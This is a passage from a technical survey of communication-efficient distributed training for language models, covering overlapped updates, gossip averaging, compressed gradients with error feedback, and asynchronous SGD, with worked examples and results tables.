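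1. The workers take H steps from the main model. Meanwhile, the average outer gradient from the previous lookahead stage arrives. Applying it to the main model gives a new lookahead model, a forecast of where the main model will go.
2. The workers take H steps from the lookahead model. Meanwhile, the average outer gradient from stage 1 arrives. The workers apply the mean of the two averages to the main model.

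All workers apply the same updates, so their shared models stay identical. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues call the method free of staleness, although half of each main update comes from a forecast of the main model. The main model changes only once every 2H steps. The workers also have to store a second model and its optimiser data, though these can be kept in ordinary memory outside the GPU.

The table compares final losses at H = 30. "Delayed" means that the workers apply the whole average one round late.

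| Method | 134 million parameters, 2 workers | 134 million, 4 workers | 134 million, 16 workers | 500 million, 4 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, no overlap | 2.941 | 2.961 | 3.143 | 2.557 |
| LACCO | 2.953 | 2.988 | 3.154 | 2.561 |
| Eager | 2.946 | 3.020 | 3.445 | 2.576 |
| Delayed | 3.027 | 3.117 | 3.353 | 2.675 |

With 16 workers, eager updates did worse even than delayed ones. The outer learning rate may be responsible. *Eager Updates* had to cut it to a quarter to keep delayed updates stable, and with 16 workers, fifteen-sixteenths of an eager update is delayed.

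LACCO came close to DiLoCo in all four columns, but it compared less well in longer rounds, probably because the two versions of the model move further apart. With the smaller model, LACCO reached 2.959 at H = 15, against 2.960 for DiLoCo, and 3.103 at H = 75, against 3.016. On a 0.5 Gbps network, where computing and exchange each took about 50 seconds, LACCO made the 500-million-parameter run 1.89 times as fast as DiLoCo, close to the maximum factor of 2 that overlap can achieve. At 5 Gbps the gain was only 7%.

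Kopyshevskiy and colleagues also prove that the method converges for smooth non-convex losses when SGD is both the inner and the outer optimiser. The theorem uses an outer learning rate of 30, compared with DiLoCo's usual 0.7, and requires very small local steps, which makes the method resemble large-batch SGD. The proof shows that the two-stage scheme is sound in principle, but H and the learning rates still have to be chosen through training runs.

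### Averaging with a few partners

In the methods described so far, every worker takes part in every average. In gossip averaging, each worker exchanges its model with only one or a few others, and information spreads through the group over several rounds. The workers' copies are never quite equal, so it matters how quickly they approach each other.

Suppose four workers hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12, whose mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean add up to 80. If the workers form two pairs and each worker replaces its value with the pair's mean, the total falls to 64, 16 or 0, depending on the pairing. With random pairs, it falls on average to a third of its original value. For M workers, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general factor as (M − 2)/(2(M − 1)), which is close to one half when M is large.

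Fixed partners can be much slower. Suppose the workers form a ring, and each replaces its value with half its own plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The most stubborn disagreement is one in which one side of the ring is too high and the other too low. Each exchange reduces it by a fixed share, which is the spectral gap:

spectral gap = (1 − cos(2π/M)) / 2

| Workers | Spectral gap of the ring | Exchanges to halve the distance, ring | Exchanges to halve the distance, random pairs |
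|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 0.0096 | 72 | 1.9 |

Doubling the size of the ring roughly quadruples the number of exchanges needed, while random pairs need about two regardless of group size. A developer can get clear guidance on this from theory before any training.

A butterfly pattern pairs workers on a fixed schedule. With eight workers, each averages first with its neighbour, then with the worker two places away, then with the one four places away. After these three rounds all eight have the exact mean, provided that no worker trains in between and no message fails. In 2013 Zhao and Canny proposed spreading such rounds over successive updates, a method they called butterfly mixing. Cagnasso and colleagues prefer random partners to fixed schedules, which are typically designed for a particular network and may mix less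 well.

Gossip reduces traffic by at most about half compared with a ring all-reduce, in which each worker sends just under two copies of the model. A gossip worker sends one copy if it exchanges with one partner and two if it exchanges with two. *NoLoCo* (2025), which replaces the all-reduce in DiLoCo with exchanges between random pairs, justifies this partly by saying that the overhead of full synchronisation grows with the square of the group size, but that isn't true of a ring. The stronger argument is that a pair doesn't have to wait for the slowest worker in the whole group, and a failed message affects only two workers. Gossip has no advantage with only two sites, because the pair is the whole group.

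Whether imperfect agreement harms the model is a separate question. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues let each worker start its next round from its own outer update while the workers average their models in the background. At the end of the round, each worker applies its new outer gradient to the averaged model. A second, blocking exchange can first average the outer gradients. For SGD and under strong stability assumptions, they prove that

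average squared distance between workers ≤ 2η²σ²H × (1 + ρ₂/(1 − ρ₁)).

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of squared disagreement that remain after the background exchange and the blocking exchange, respectively. Full averaging in the background with no blocking exchange gives ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₂ = 1, so the bound is only twice that of DiLoCo and the workers never wait. In experiments, the measured distances followed the order the formula predicts, but training quality did not. The researchers then measured which parts of the model were most sensitive to disagreement, and tested extra averaging for only the embeddings, the output layer and the first two layers.

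### Gossip with local steps

Cagnasso and colleagues' method, GASLoC, combines gossip with local steps and outer momentum. After H local steps, a worker compares the model it had at the start of the round with its own current model and those of its partners. It averages the differences and passes the result to its outer optimiser. If every worker is a partner of every other worker, GASLoC is the same as DiLoCo.

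In theory, outer momentum reduces the number of exchanges needed for agreement from the order of 1/gap to the order of its square root. For the ring of 32 workers above, that is from about 100 to about 10. The theorem covers momentum for fixed networks, but sets it to zero for random partners. In the experiments random partners did use momentum, so the proof does not cover the variant that performed best. These are its losses at H = 30:

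| Partners | 134 million parameters, 8 workers | 134 million, 16 workers | 134 million, 32 workers | 551 million, 8 workers | 551 million, 16 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (DiLoCo) | 3.30 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| Two, fixed ring | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.81 | 2.68 | 2.79 |
| One, random | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.66 | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| Two, random | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 2.64 | 2.72 |

The spectral gap explains the poor result of the ring with 32 workers. The run had only about 45 exchanges, while simple averaging would need 72 to halve the disagreement that shrinks most slowly. But with 16 workers the fixed ring did slightly better than random pairs, despite its much smaller gap, probably because each worker receives from two partners instead of one. A developer can use the gap to identify patterns to avoid in large groups, but not to predict how much a given amount of disagreement will raise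 the loss.

For the larger model, exchanging with two random partners did as well as DiLoCo with 8 workers but worse with 16. This sends as much data as an all-reduce, so it is worth using only where waiting or failures are the problem. Cagnasso and colleagues simulated such a case, with one worker on a much slower link, and reached a given loss well before DiLoCo did. *NoLoCo* reports perplexity up to 4% better than DiLoCo's for random pairs, whereas the pairs in the table are about 3% worse for the larger model with 8 workers. The methods use different outer updates, and differences this small can also depend on how well each team tuned DiLoCo.

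To reduce the volume of data as well, workers have to send their partners less than a full model. *SPICE* (2026) does this by combining gossip with sparse messages and a memory of what earlier messages left out.

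## Sending compressed updates

Local steps make exchanges less frequent, and gossip limits how many workers take part in each one. Workers can also send smaller messages. Streaming DiLoCo compresses them mildly, by rounding every number to 4 bits. Stronger compression leaves out 97% or more of the numbers and relies on error feedback to compensate for the omissions.

### Four ways to shorten a message

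A worker can compress its gradient by using fewer bits for each number. QSGD, which Alistarh and colleagues introduced in 2017, rounds each number at random to one of the two nearest permitted levels. Suppose the gradient is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the levels are half a unit apart. QSGD rounds 0.8 up to 1 with probability 0.6 and down to 0.5 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.8. One possible message is (1, −0.5, 0, 0.5). Each number takes 3 bits, which is enough to distinguish the five levels from −1 to 1.

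Reducing each entry to its sign takes one bit per entry. The worker sends (+, −, +, +) and the average size of the entries, 0.4, and the receiver reconstructs (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Top-k compression keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and treats the rest as zero. With k = 2, the worker sends 0.8 and 0.4 with their positions, and the receiver reconstructs (0.8, 0, 0, 0.4).

Low-rank compression works on matrices, which hold most of a model's parameters. Suppose the gradient of a small weight matrix has the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9). Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the worker can send that row and the multipliers (2, 1, 3), which is six numbers instead of nine. Real gradients follow such a pattern only roughly, so the worker sends a few rows and columns that approximate them. Chen, He and colleagues explain in *Greedy Low-Rank Gradient Compression for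 Distributed Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2025) that PowerSGD, from 2019, improves its approximation a little at every step instead of searching for the best one each time.

The table shows the four methods applied to the 10-billion-parameter model from the two-site example. The last row is calculated as if all the model's matrices were 4,096 by 4,096.

| Message | Size in gigabits | Can a ring add the messages up as they are? |
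|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, 16 bits | 160 | Yes |
| 4 bits per number | 40 | No, the sums need more bits |
| Signs | 10 | No, the sums need more bits |
| Largest 1% of entries, with positions | 2.8 | No, the positions differ |
| Four rows and four columns per matrix | 0.3 | Yes, if all workers use the same rows or columns |

An engineer can fill in this table without knowing what a gradient is for, but how much of the gradient survives compression depends on the sizes of its entries. Chen, He and colleagues note that rounding suits gradients whose entries are similar in size, while leaving entries out suits gradients in which most entries are close to zero. Researchers have to measure which description fits a language model's gradients.

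### Bias and error feedback

Theorists distinguish two properties of a compressor C. It is unbiased if its output is right on average:

E[C(g)] = g

QSGD's random rounding has this property, so the errors of many workers tend to cancel. A compressor is contractive if, on average, it loses at most a fixed share 1 − α of the squared length of whatever it compresses, where α is above 0 and at most 1:

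E‖C(g) − g‖² ≤ (1 − α) ‖g‖²

The squares of the four entries above add up to 0.90. Top-k with k = 2 leaves a squared error of 0.10, and sending the signs leaves 0.26. For a gradient with d entries, top-k is contractive with α = k/d, because the k largest entries account for at least that share of the sum of squares. It is also biased, since it always drops the small entries.

This bias can stop a parameter from learning. If the gradient is (1, 0.4) at every step and the worker sends only the larger entry, the second parameter never moves. When the workers' data differ, biased compression can even make the error grow exponentially. *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (Gruntkowska, Tovmasyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a known example of this with just three simple quadratic losses.

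Error feedback, which Seide and colleagues introduced in 2014 for 1-bit gradients, corrects the bias. The worker keeps a remainder e, which starts at zero. At each step it adds the remainder to the new gradient, sends a compressed version of the sum and keeps the difference:

p_t = g_t + e_(t−1)

e_t = p_t − C(p_t)

With the constant gradient (1, 0.4), this gives the following steps.

| Step | Gradient plus remainder | Sent | New remainder |
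|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| 2 | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| 3 | (1, 1.2) | (0, 1.2) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (2, 0.4) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.4) |

At the third step the second entry has grown to 1.2, so the worker sends it. After four steps the messages add up to (4, 1.2) and the gradients to (4, 1.6), and the worker still holds the missing 0.4.

A short derivation shows why this also helps when gradients change. The model moves by w_(t+1) = w_t − ηC(p_t). Now consider the point v_t = w_t − ηe_(t−1), where the model would be if the worker had sent everything. Since C(p_t) + e_t = p_t,

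v_(t+1) = w_t − η(C(p_t) + e_t) = w_t − η(g_t + e_(t−1)) = v_t − ηg_t.

So v follows ordinary SGD, except that the worker computes its gradient at w instead of v. Stich's proof for local SGD has the same structure, with the average of the workers' models in place of v. In both proofs, the main task is to bound the distance between v and the point where the gradient is computed. If no gradient is longer than G, the contractive property keeps the remainder below 2G/α. When the worker sends only the largest 1% of entries, α can be as low as 0.01, so this bound can be as high as 200G. α is that low only when the entries are nearly equal in size. Even when α is higher, the worker sends each entry only once every 100 steps on average, so much of each update comes from old gradients.

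### What the theorems prove

According to Gruntkowska and colleagues, error feedback was a heuristic with limited theory until 2021, when Richtárik and colleagues published a variant called EF21. In EF21, the worker and the receiver both keep an estimate of the worker's gradient, and the worker sends only a compressed correction to that estimate. If the gradient stays at (1, 0.4), the first message changes the estimate from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the second changes it to (1, 0.4), leaving nothing to correct.

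*An All-Reduce Compatible Top-K Compressor for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical theorem for EF21 with momentum. The theorem covers smooth, non-convex losses and assumes unbiased gradient noise with bounded variance. With N workers and T steps, the average squared gradient eventually falls in proportion to σ/√(NT), as fast as without compression. Compression adds only terms that shrink faster, such as one proportional to 1/(αT).

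The number of steps before this rate takes hold depends on the compressor. Ignoring constants, it is N/σ² without compression or when workers send random entries, but N³/σ² for top-k. With eight workers (N = 8), top-k would need 64 times as many steps.

In experiments, top-k does better than choosing entries at random, the reverse of the theorem's ranking. When Chen, Ma and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model and sent 20% of the entries, the final perplexity was 29.2 with top-k and 36.3 with random entries. The theorem's guarantee covers bad cases that may not arise in training, and it doesn't account for how much useful information the largest entries carry.

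Low-rank compression shows the same mismatch between practice and theory. According to Chen, He and colleagues, PowerSGD performs well but has no convergence proof for noisy gradients. When noise exceeds the true gradient, the best low-rank approximation mostly reproduces the noise. Random directions avoid this problem and are easier to analyse, but they slow training. Their method, GreedyLore, combines the best directions with error feedback, and they prove that its convergence rate has the same leading term, σ/√(NT).

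### Positions, rings and partial sums

In the two-site example, the largest 1% of 10 billion entries is 100 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take 1.6 gigabits, but the receiver also needs to know where they belong. A position among 10 billion takes 34 bits, more than twice as much as the value. Workers therefore divide the gradient into blocks of 4,096 and pick the largest 1% within each block. A position inside a block takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096, and the message comes to

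100 million × (16 + 12) bits = 2.8 gigabits,

Compressing the updates reduces the data sent by a factor of 57, so the exchange takes 0.28 seconds instead of 16. The machines compute 93% of the time while still exchanging updates at every step.

Two sites can swap these messages directly. In a ring, each worker adds its own values to a partial sum and passes it on, but workers generally choose different positions, so the sum grows as it travels. If one worker sends entries 3 and 17 and the next sends 5 and 40, the sum already has four entries. Workers usually avoid this by collecting everyone's messages separately, so each of N workers receives N − 1 messages. In a ring all-reduce of the full gradient, each worker receives the equivalent of just under two gradients, however many workers take part. If each message is 57 times smaller than the full gradient, compression stops reducing traffic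 at about 114 workers.

When workers choose separately which gradient entries to send, they can also discard the entries they agree on. Chen, Ma and colleagues give an example with two workers whose gradients are (−1, 0.1) and (1, 0.1). Each worker sends only its first entry, which is the largest in magnitude. These entries cancel, so the average message is (0, 0), while the true average gradient is (0, 0.1).

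Their method, ARC-Top-K, has the workers agree on positions first. Every worker multiplies each row of its gradient matrix by the same narrow random matrix to get a short summary of the row. An all-reduce averages the summaries, all workers pick the rows with the largest averages, and a second all-reduce adds up those rows. Because the workers all pick the same rows, they don't need to send positions. In the example above, the first entries cancel in the summaries, so the workers would choose the second.

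The table shows results for sending 20% of the gradient.

| Method | Seconds per step, 1 billion parameters | Perplexity, 130 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 3.09 | 24.7 |
| Top-k | 2.96 | 29.2 |
| Random entries | 0.96 | 36.3 |
| ARC-Top-K | 1.21 | 26.4 |

Ordinary top-k cut the time by only 4%, and for a 60-million-parameter model it was slower than training without compression. ARC-Top-K cut the time by 61%, but its perplexity was 7% higher at the smaller size. The timing test also favoured compression, because the researchers switched off the fast links between four GPUs and gave each GPU only one text per step, which left little computing to do.

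Rounded numbers cause a different problem in a ring. The sum of two 4-bit numbers may not fit into 4 bits. Workers can reserve more bits for the sums, which gives up part of the saving, or round again after every addition, which adds a new error at every stop. Han, Vargaftik and colleagues (2026), in *DynamiQ*, designed a compressor for this situation. It works in three stages:

1. The workers divide the gradient into groups of 256 entries and find each group's overall size with a small all-reduce, typically less than 1% of the full traffic.
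2. They give large groups 8 bits per entry and small ones 4 or 2, so that the average, including scale factors, is 5 bits.
3. In the main all-reduce, each worker unpacks the partial sum, adds its own values and rounds the result again, all in one pass through the GPU's memory.

The workers also coordinate their random rounding. Suppose two workers each hold 0.5 and must send 0 or 1. If they round independently, the total is 0 or 2 half the time. If they share a random number and use it in opposite ways, one rounds up whenever the other rounds down, and the total is always 1.

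Using different bit widths for different groups of gradient entries helps because neighbouring entries tend to have similar sizes. In the first gradients of two language models, Han and colleagues found that about 20 to 30% of the groups were orders of magnitude smaller than the median. The layout of a piece of networking software was chosen based on this pattern in trained models.

### When compression makes training slower

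Compressing and unpacking updates also takes time. If it takes half a second per step in the two-site example, the delay hardly matters, because compression saves almost 16 seconds between the sites. On an 800 Gbps network, where the exchange takes 0.2 seconds and most of it could happen while the GPUs are computing, compression would lengthen every step.

Early enthusiasm for compression often overlooked the overhead it adds. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Agarwal and colleagues on the limited overall speed-ups when partial sums need extra bits. In Han and colleagues' own tests with eight GPUs and a 100 Gbps network, an older method called THC spent up to 42% of the time per step on a transformation that prepares the gradient for rounding. When they fine-tuned a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, three of the five rival methods either took longer than uncompressed training or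 never reached the target quality.

DynamiQ did better, bringing a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 99% of the uncompressed model's accuracy 40.8% faster than training without compression. Its final accuracy stayed within 0.1% of the uncompressed result in all four tasks. Han and colleagues chose 5 bits by experiment. With 3 bits, the Llama run completed 17% more steps per second, but the compression error was 17 times as large and the final accuracy fell.

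These runs fine-tuned small models. The error grows with the number of times workers round a partial sum. In a simulated ring of 8,192 workers, the squared error at 5 bits was almost five times the squared length of the gradient, which would make the message useless. Han and colleagues recommend 8.5 bits for a ring of that size. In a butterfly pattern, 6 bits are enough because each sum passes through far fewer workers.

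### The optimiser changes the problem

The derivation of error feedback relied on SGD adding up the updates it receives, which other optimisers don't do. In the example with the gradient (1, 0.4), the messages settle into a cycle in which the first entry is 2, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1.2. Their averages are still 1 and 0.4, so error feedback loses nothing. But Adam divides the average by the root of the average square, which is now 1.29 for the first entry and 0.69 for the second. Without compression, Adam would move both parameters at the same speed. With it, they move at 77% and 58% of that speed.

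Muon is even more sensitive, because it evens out the directions of a whole matrix, and removing most of the entries changes those directions a lot. Gruntkowska and colleagues solve this with EF21. Each worker sends compressed corrections that update the receiver's estimate of its momentum, and Muon uses the average of these estimates, which has no entries missing because of compression. They prove that when gradients are noisy, the gradient's size falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4) over T steps, which matches the best known guarantees without compression. When they trained the small language model NanoGPT, the workers sent up to seven times less data with no loss of accuracy.

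DeMo (Decoupled Momentum), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the unsent remainder in the momentum. Each worker adds its gradients to its own momentum and never synchronises all of it. At every step, the worker cuts the momentum into blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a sum of waves. It sends the strongest waves and subtracts them from its momentum. The workers average what they receive and use only the signs of the result, so every parameter moves by the same amount.

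Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested which parts of this design matter. Choosing the largest entries from each whole matrix gave a loss of 3.48. Choosing them block by block gave 2.87, the transform alone gave 2.84, and both together gave 2.83, so either change alone provides almost all the benefit. They hypothesise that both changes stop a few extreme values from dominating a worker's message.

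DeMo was designed for models that fit on one GPU. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with FlexDeMo, which shards the model over the GPUs inside each machine, where links are fast, and sends only the strongest components of the momentum between machines. FlexDeMo reached a similar loss to AdamW with full synchronisation, and training was substantially faster. *DeToNATION* also places DeMo and DiLoCo in one framework, which makes it easier to vary what workers exchange and how often.

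### Top-k with local steps

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues introduce, joins top-k compression with DiLoCo's local steps. After its H local steps, each worker updates its remainder e with its outer gradient Δ, sends part of it and keeps the rest:

e ← 0.95e + Δ

message = the largest entries of e in each block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits

e ← e − message

The shared model moves by the average message times an outer learning rate. Unlike DiLoCo, SparseLoCo has no outer momentum.

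Outer momentum made DiLoCo better than plain averaging, but removing it may make sense when updates are heavily compressed. When Sarfi and colleagues added top-k to ordinary DiLoCo, the loss rose sharply at high compression, with or without error feedback. They suspect that outer momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that are sent.

Their next experiments suggest that the remainder can replace momentum. With H = 15, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. When each worker kept its own momentum and the workers averaged the results, the loss was 2.759. This is mathematically identical to using outer momentum, because the average of the workers' momenta is the momentum of their average update. The researchers then deleted the largest 25% of entries in each worker's momentum after every exchange, and the loss barely changed, at 2.761. Momentum trimmed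 in this way is almost the same as SparseLoCo's remainder.

The table compares the methods on a 512-million-parameter model trained with eight workers on 10 billion tokens. The last column shows the size of a message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Entries sent | Loss | Message | Exchanges | Total sent per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW | 100% | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB |
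| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

With 3.12% of the entries, SparseLoCo nearly matched data-parallel training while sending almost 900 times less data. Sending more entries made the model worse, and at 25% the loss was 2.77. If a worker sends everything, nothing remains in e, and the method becomes DiLoCo without outer momentum. The convergence theorems treat compression as an error to keep small, so nothing in them suggests that a model could learn better from a smaller message.

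The best share of entries to send depends on H. It was 3.12% at H = 15, between 12.5% and 25% at H = 50, and 25% at H = 100. In each case the workers sent about 0.2% to 0.5% of the parameters per local step, but the loss rose from 2.70 at H = 15 to 2.78 at H = 50 and 2.82 at H = 100. For similar traffic, short rounds with very sparse messages were therefore clearly better than long rounds with fuller ones. This makes SparseLoCo better suited to links with low bandwidth but tolerable latency.

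Sarfi and colleagues chose two more settings by experiment, sending the largest entries and rounding their values to 2 bits. Sending random entries instead raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98. Rounding to 2 bits did not raise the loss, but rounding to 1 bit raised it to 4.79. In the tests for *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2 bits were too few. Error feedback probably explains part of the difference, but SparseLoCo also fits its four rounding levels to the values in each message. At 2 bits per value, the positions of the entries take up most of the message, so Sarfi and colleagues compress those too, from 12 bits each to 6.6 at a density of 3.12%.

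In the two-site example, such a message would contain 2.7 gigabits and replace 15 exchanges of 160 gigabits each. Sending it over the 60 seconds of computing between messages would require 45 megabits per second, less than many home connections provide. Sarfi and colleagues measured a compression overhead of 0.03% per round, so compression would add very little to the computing.

SparseLoCo's advantage in quality over DiLoCo is less certain for large models. With 2 billion parameters, 16 workers and H = 50, the loss was 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data-parallel training. Adding workers still increases the loss. At H = 50, SparseLoCo's best loss for the 512-million-parameter model rose from 2.78 with eight workers to 2.88 with 32, compared with 2.93 for DiLoCo. The saving in traffic carries over to larger models, and a group has used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter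 model over the internet.

### Compressing the optimiser's memory

Some methods with local steps also synchronise Adam's two running averages, which helps to prove convergence but triples the traffic. *LoRDO* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) applies low-rank compression to these averages, storing them in a small number of directions to save memory and communication. The workers still exchange the outer gradient in full.

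The hard part is choosing the directions. If each worker derives them from its own small batch, they are noisy and differ between workers. It is better to derive them from the outer gradient, which combines many steps from all workers, but this can confine training to the directions chosen first. Suppose a model has two directions and the workers start with only the first. All their steps go in that direction, so the outer gradient contains nothing else, and the first direction is chosen again. Training stalled in this way in tests with a 16-million-parameter model.

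Jovanović and colleagues add a share of the full, uncompressed gradient to every local step so that the model is not limited to the compressed directions. This requires no extra communication, because each worker already computes that gradient. They trained a 720-million-parameter model on four workers that exchanged updates every 32 steps and kept 256 of 2,048 directions.

| Method | Directions kept | Exchange | Perplexity |
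|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 2,048 | Every step | 9.85 |
| Local steps | 2,048 | Every 32 steps | 9.98 |
| Data-parallel | 256 | Every step | 10.34 |
| LoRDO | 256 | Every 32 steps | 10.41 |

Jovanović and colleagues emphasise that LoRDO comes within 1% of the low-rank data-parallel run with about a tenth of the communication. Compared with full data-parallel training, it communicates about 25 times less, but its perplexity is 5.7% higher. Most of that increase comes from keeping fewer directions, since local steps alone raise perplexity only slightly. By the paper's formula, LoRDO sends about 2.2 times less data than methods that synchronise Adam's averages in full, so a developer with enough memory would save more communication by taking longer rounds or not sending the averages at all. LoRDO is most useful when the GPUs are short of memory. It has no convergence proof so far.

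### Where error feedback stops working

All these methods depend on workers repeatedly sending gradients for the same parameters, so that a worker can add what it leaves out of one gradient to the next. This doesn't work for the activations in tensor parallelism, which are partial results that the GPUs add up with an all-reduce in every layer. Each set of activations belongs to one piece of text, and the GPUs never send it again. *ECHO* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which error feedback on activations was no better than plain compression.

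Xie and colleagues found a different kind of repetition. In most language models, every layer adds its results to the same running list of numbers, the hidden state. Each all-reduce sums different data, but every sum is added to the hidden state, so a later all-reduce can make up for an earlier rounding error.

Suppose two GPUs contribute 2.1 and 3.2 to a sum, and the compressed all-reduce returns 5 instead of 5.3. Each GPU subtracts half the result, 2.5, from its own contribution, which gives −0.4 and 0.7. These differences add up to the missing 0.3, although neither GPU has the true sum. If both GPUs add their differences to their next contributions, the hidden state recovers the 0.3. ECHO uses moving averages of such differences and returns three quarters of each error.

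The correction arrives after the layer in between has already used the wrong value, so the theory needs two parts. The first shows that if ECHO returned errors in full, the total error in the hidden state would stay below about 2.1 times the largest single error, whatever the errors were. Without correction, it could reach 56 times the largest single error in a model with 28 layers. To show that the model's output also stays accurate, Xie and colleagues must assume that the network doesn't keep amplifying errors from layer to layer, which is a property of trained models and can't be determined from the hardware.

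With 4-bit messages, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B rose from 6.07 to 6.73 without correction and to 6.36 with it. The speed depended on careful programming. For a 1-gigabyte message, the standard 16-bit all-reduce took 9.0 milliseconds and ECHO took 4.3 milliseconds. Running the same correction as separate operations took 17.5 milliseconds, almost twice as long as the standard all-reduce without compression.

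On an otherwise idle network, ECHO made training steps at most 1.09 times as fast, because the all-reduce had taken up less than a fifth of each step. In a separate run with a 600-million-parameter model, the final loss was up to 0.9% higher than with 16-bit messages. If larger models show a similar difference, ECHO saves time on an idle network only if making up that difference takes less than about 9% more steps. With heavy background traffic, steps were up to 1.38 times as fast, which raises that limit to as much as about 38%.

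## Letting machines run without waiting for each other

Local steps and compression reduce the time spent sending data, but they do little about slow machines. If one worker takes 20% longer than the others on each round, the others are idle for a sixth of the time, however fast the network is. Asynchronous training removes this wait. Each worker sends its gradient as soon as it has finished, takes the current version of the model and continues. By the time the gradient arrives, however, other workers have changed the model. The gradient's staleness, or delay, is the number of updates made since its worker took a copy of the model.

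### The largest stable step

Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and a quadratic loss with its minimum at 0, so that the gradient is the curvature times x. Let c be the learning rate multiplied by the curvature. If every gradient is d updates old, training follows the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) − c·x(t−d).

Without delay, each step multiplies x by 1 − c, so x approaches 0 for any c between 0 and 2, and reaches it in one step when c = 1. With a delay of one update, x never settles at 0 when c = 1. Starting from 1 and 1, it repeats the values 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 forever. The first update brings x to 0, the best value, but the next uses the gradient from when x was still 1, which pushes x past 0.

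To find the limit for any delay, we can try x(t) = ω^t, where ω may be a complex number so that the formula can describe swings. Substituting it into the rule gives

ω^d (1 − ω) = c.

The swings neither grow nor shrink when ω has length 1, which means ω = e^(iθ), with θ the angle the swing advances per step. The factor 1 − ω then has length 2 sin(θ/2) and angle θ/2 − π/2, and ω^d adds an angle of dθ. Since c is a positive real number, the angles must cancel. The smallest solution is θ = π/(2d + 1), which gives

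largest stable c = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

| Delay d | Largest stable c | Length of one swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 steps |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 steps |

For long delays the limit is close to 1.57/d, so doubling the delay halves the largest usable learning rate. With a delay of ten updates, a developer who was already at the limit without delay would have to cut the rate to about a thirteenth, and progress in the flat directions of the loss would slow accordingly. The formula comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *PipeMare*, confirmed it on a regression with 12 parameters and also showed that the limit still falls as 1/d when the optimiser uses momentum.

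### Asynchronous SGD and the return to waiting

The best-known early method is *HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011), in which the processors of one computer update a shared model without locking it. They may overwrite each other's work, but this does little harm if each training example involves only a few parameters. In a film recommender, for example, one rating changes only the numbers that describe one user and one film, so two processors rarely update the same ones. Lock-free training was about ten times faster than the alternatives with locks.

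Their theorem shows how much depends on this sparsity. Compared with training on one processor, the guaranteed number of steps grows by the factor

1 + 6τρ + 6τ²Ω√Δ.

Here τ is the longest delay, Ω is the largest number of parameters that one example involves, Δ is the largest fraction of examples that involve any one parameter, and ρ is the largest fraction of examples that have a parameter in common with any one example. In a dense neural network every example involves every parameter, so ρ and Δ are 1 and Ω is the number of parameters in the model. With 10 billion parameters and a delay of one update, the factor is about 60 billion, which makes the guarantee useless.

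Dean, Corrado and colleagues at Google (2012) applied asynchronous training to dense networks in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. In their method, Downpour SGD, many copies of a model fetch parameters from a central parameter server and send gradients back whenever they are ready. If a machine fails, the other copies continue. Dean and colleagues trained a speech model with 42 million parameters to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a GPU needed. They acknowledged that there was "little theoretical grounding" for using the method on non-convex problems. In practice, they nearly eliminated instability by giving each parameter its own adaptive learning rate and by training a single copy for a period before the others joined.

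Five years later, another Google team argued in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2017) that machines should wait for each other after all. The team measured staleness in an image classifier trained by 40 asynchronous workers. Gradients were on average 14.5 updates old for the top layer and 39 for the bottom layer, because a worker reads the bottom layer's parameters first and finishes their gradients last. The team then trained a small digit-recognition network on deliberately old gradients. Its error rose from 0.36% to 0.47% at an average staleness of 20 updates and to 0.79% at 50. Above an average staleness of 15, training became much less stable, and the team had to introduce the delay gradually and lower the initial learning rate.

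They instead waited for most of the workers. In a synchronous run with 100 workers, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of the steps, but the last one did so in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. The team therefore added backup workers, so that the parameter server could proceed once it had a set number of gradients and discard the rest. They estimated that 100 machines would train fastest if the server waited for 96. Waiting for fewer made each step shorter but the gradients noisier, so training took more steps. With 212 workers, the synchronous run finished 18 hours before the asynchronous one, and its accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. With 53 workers, the synchronous run took three hours longer than the asynchronous one.

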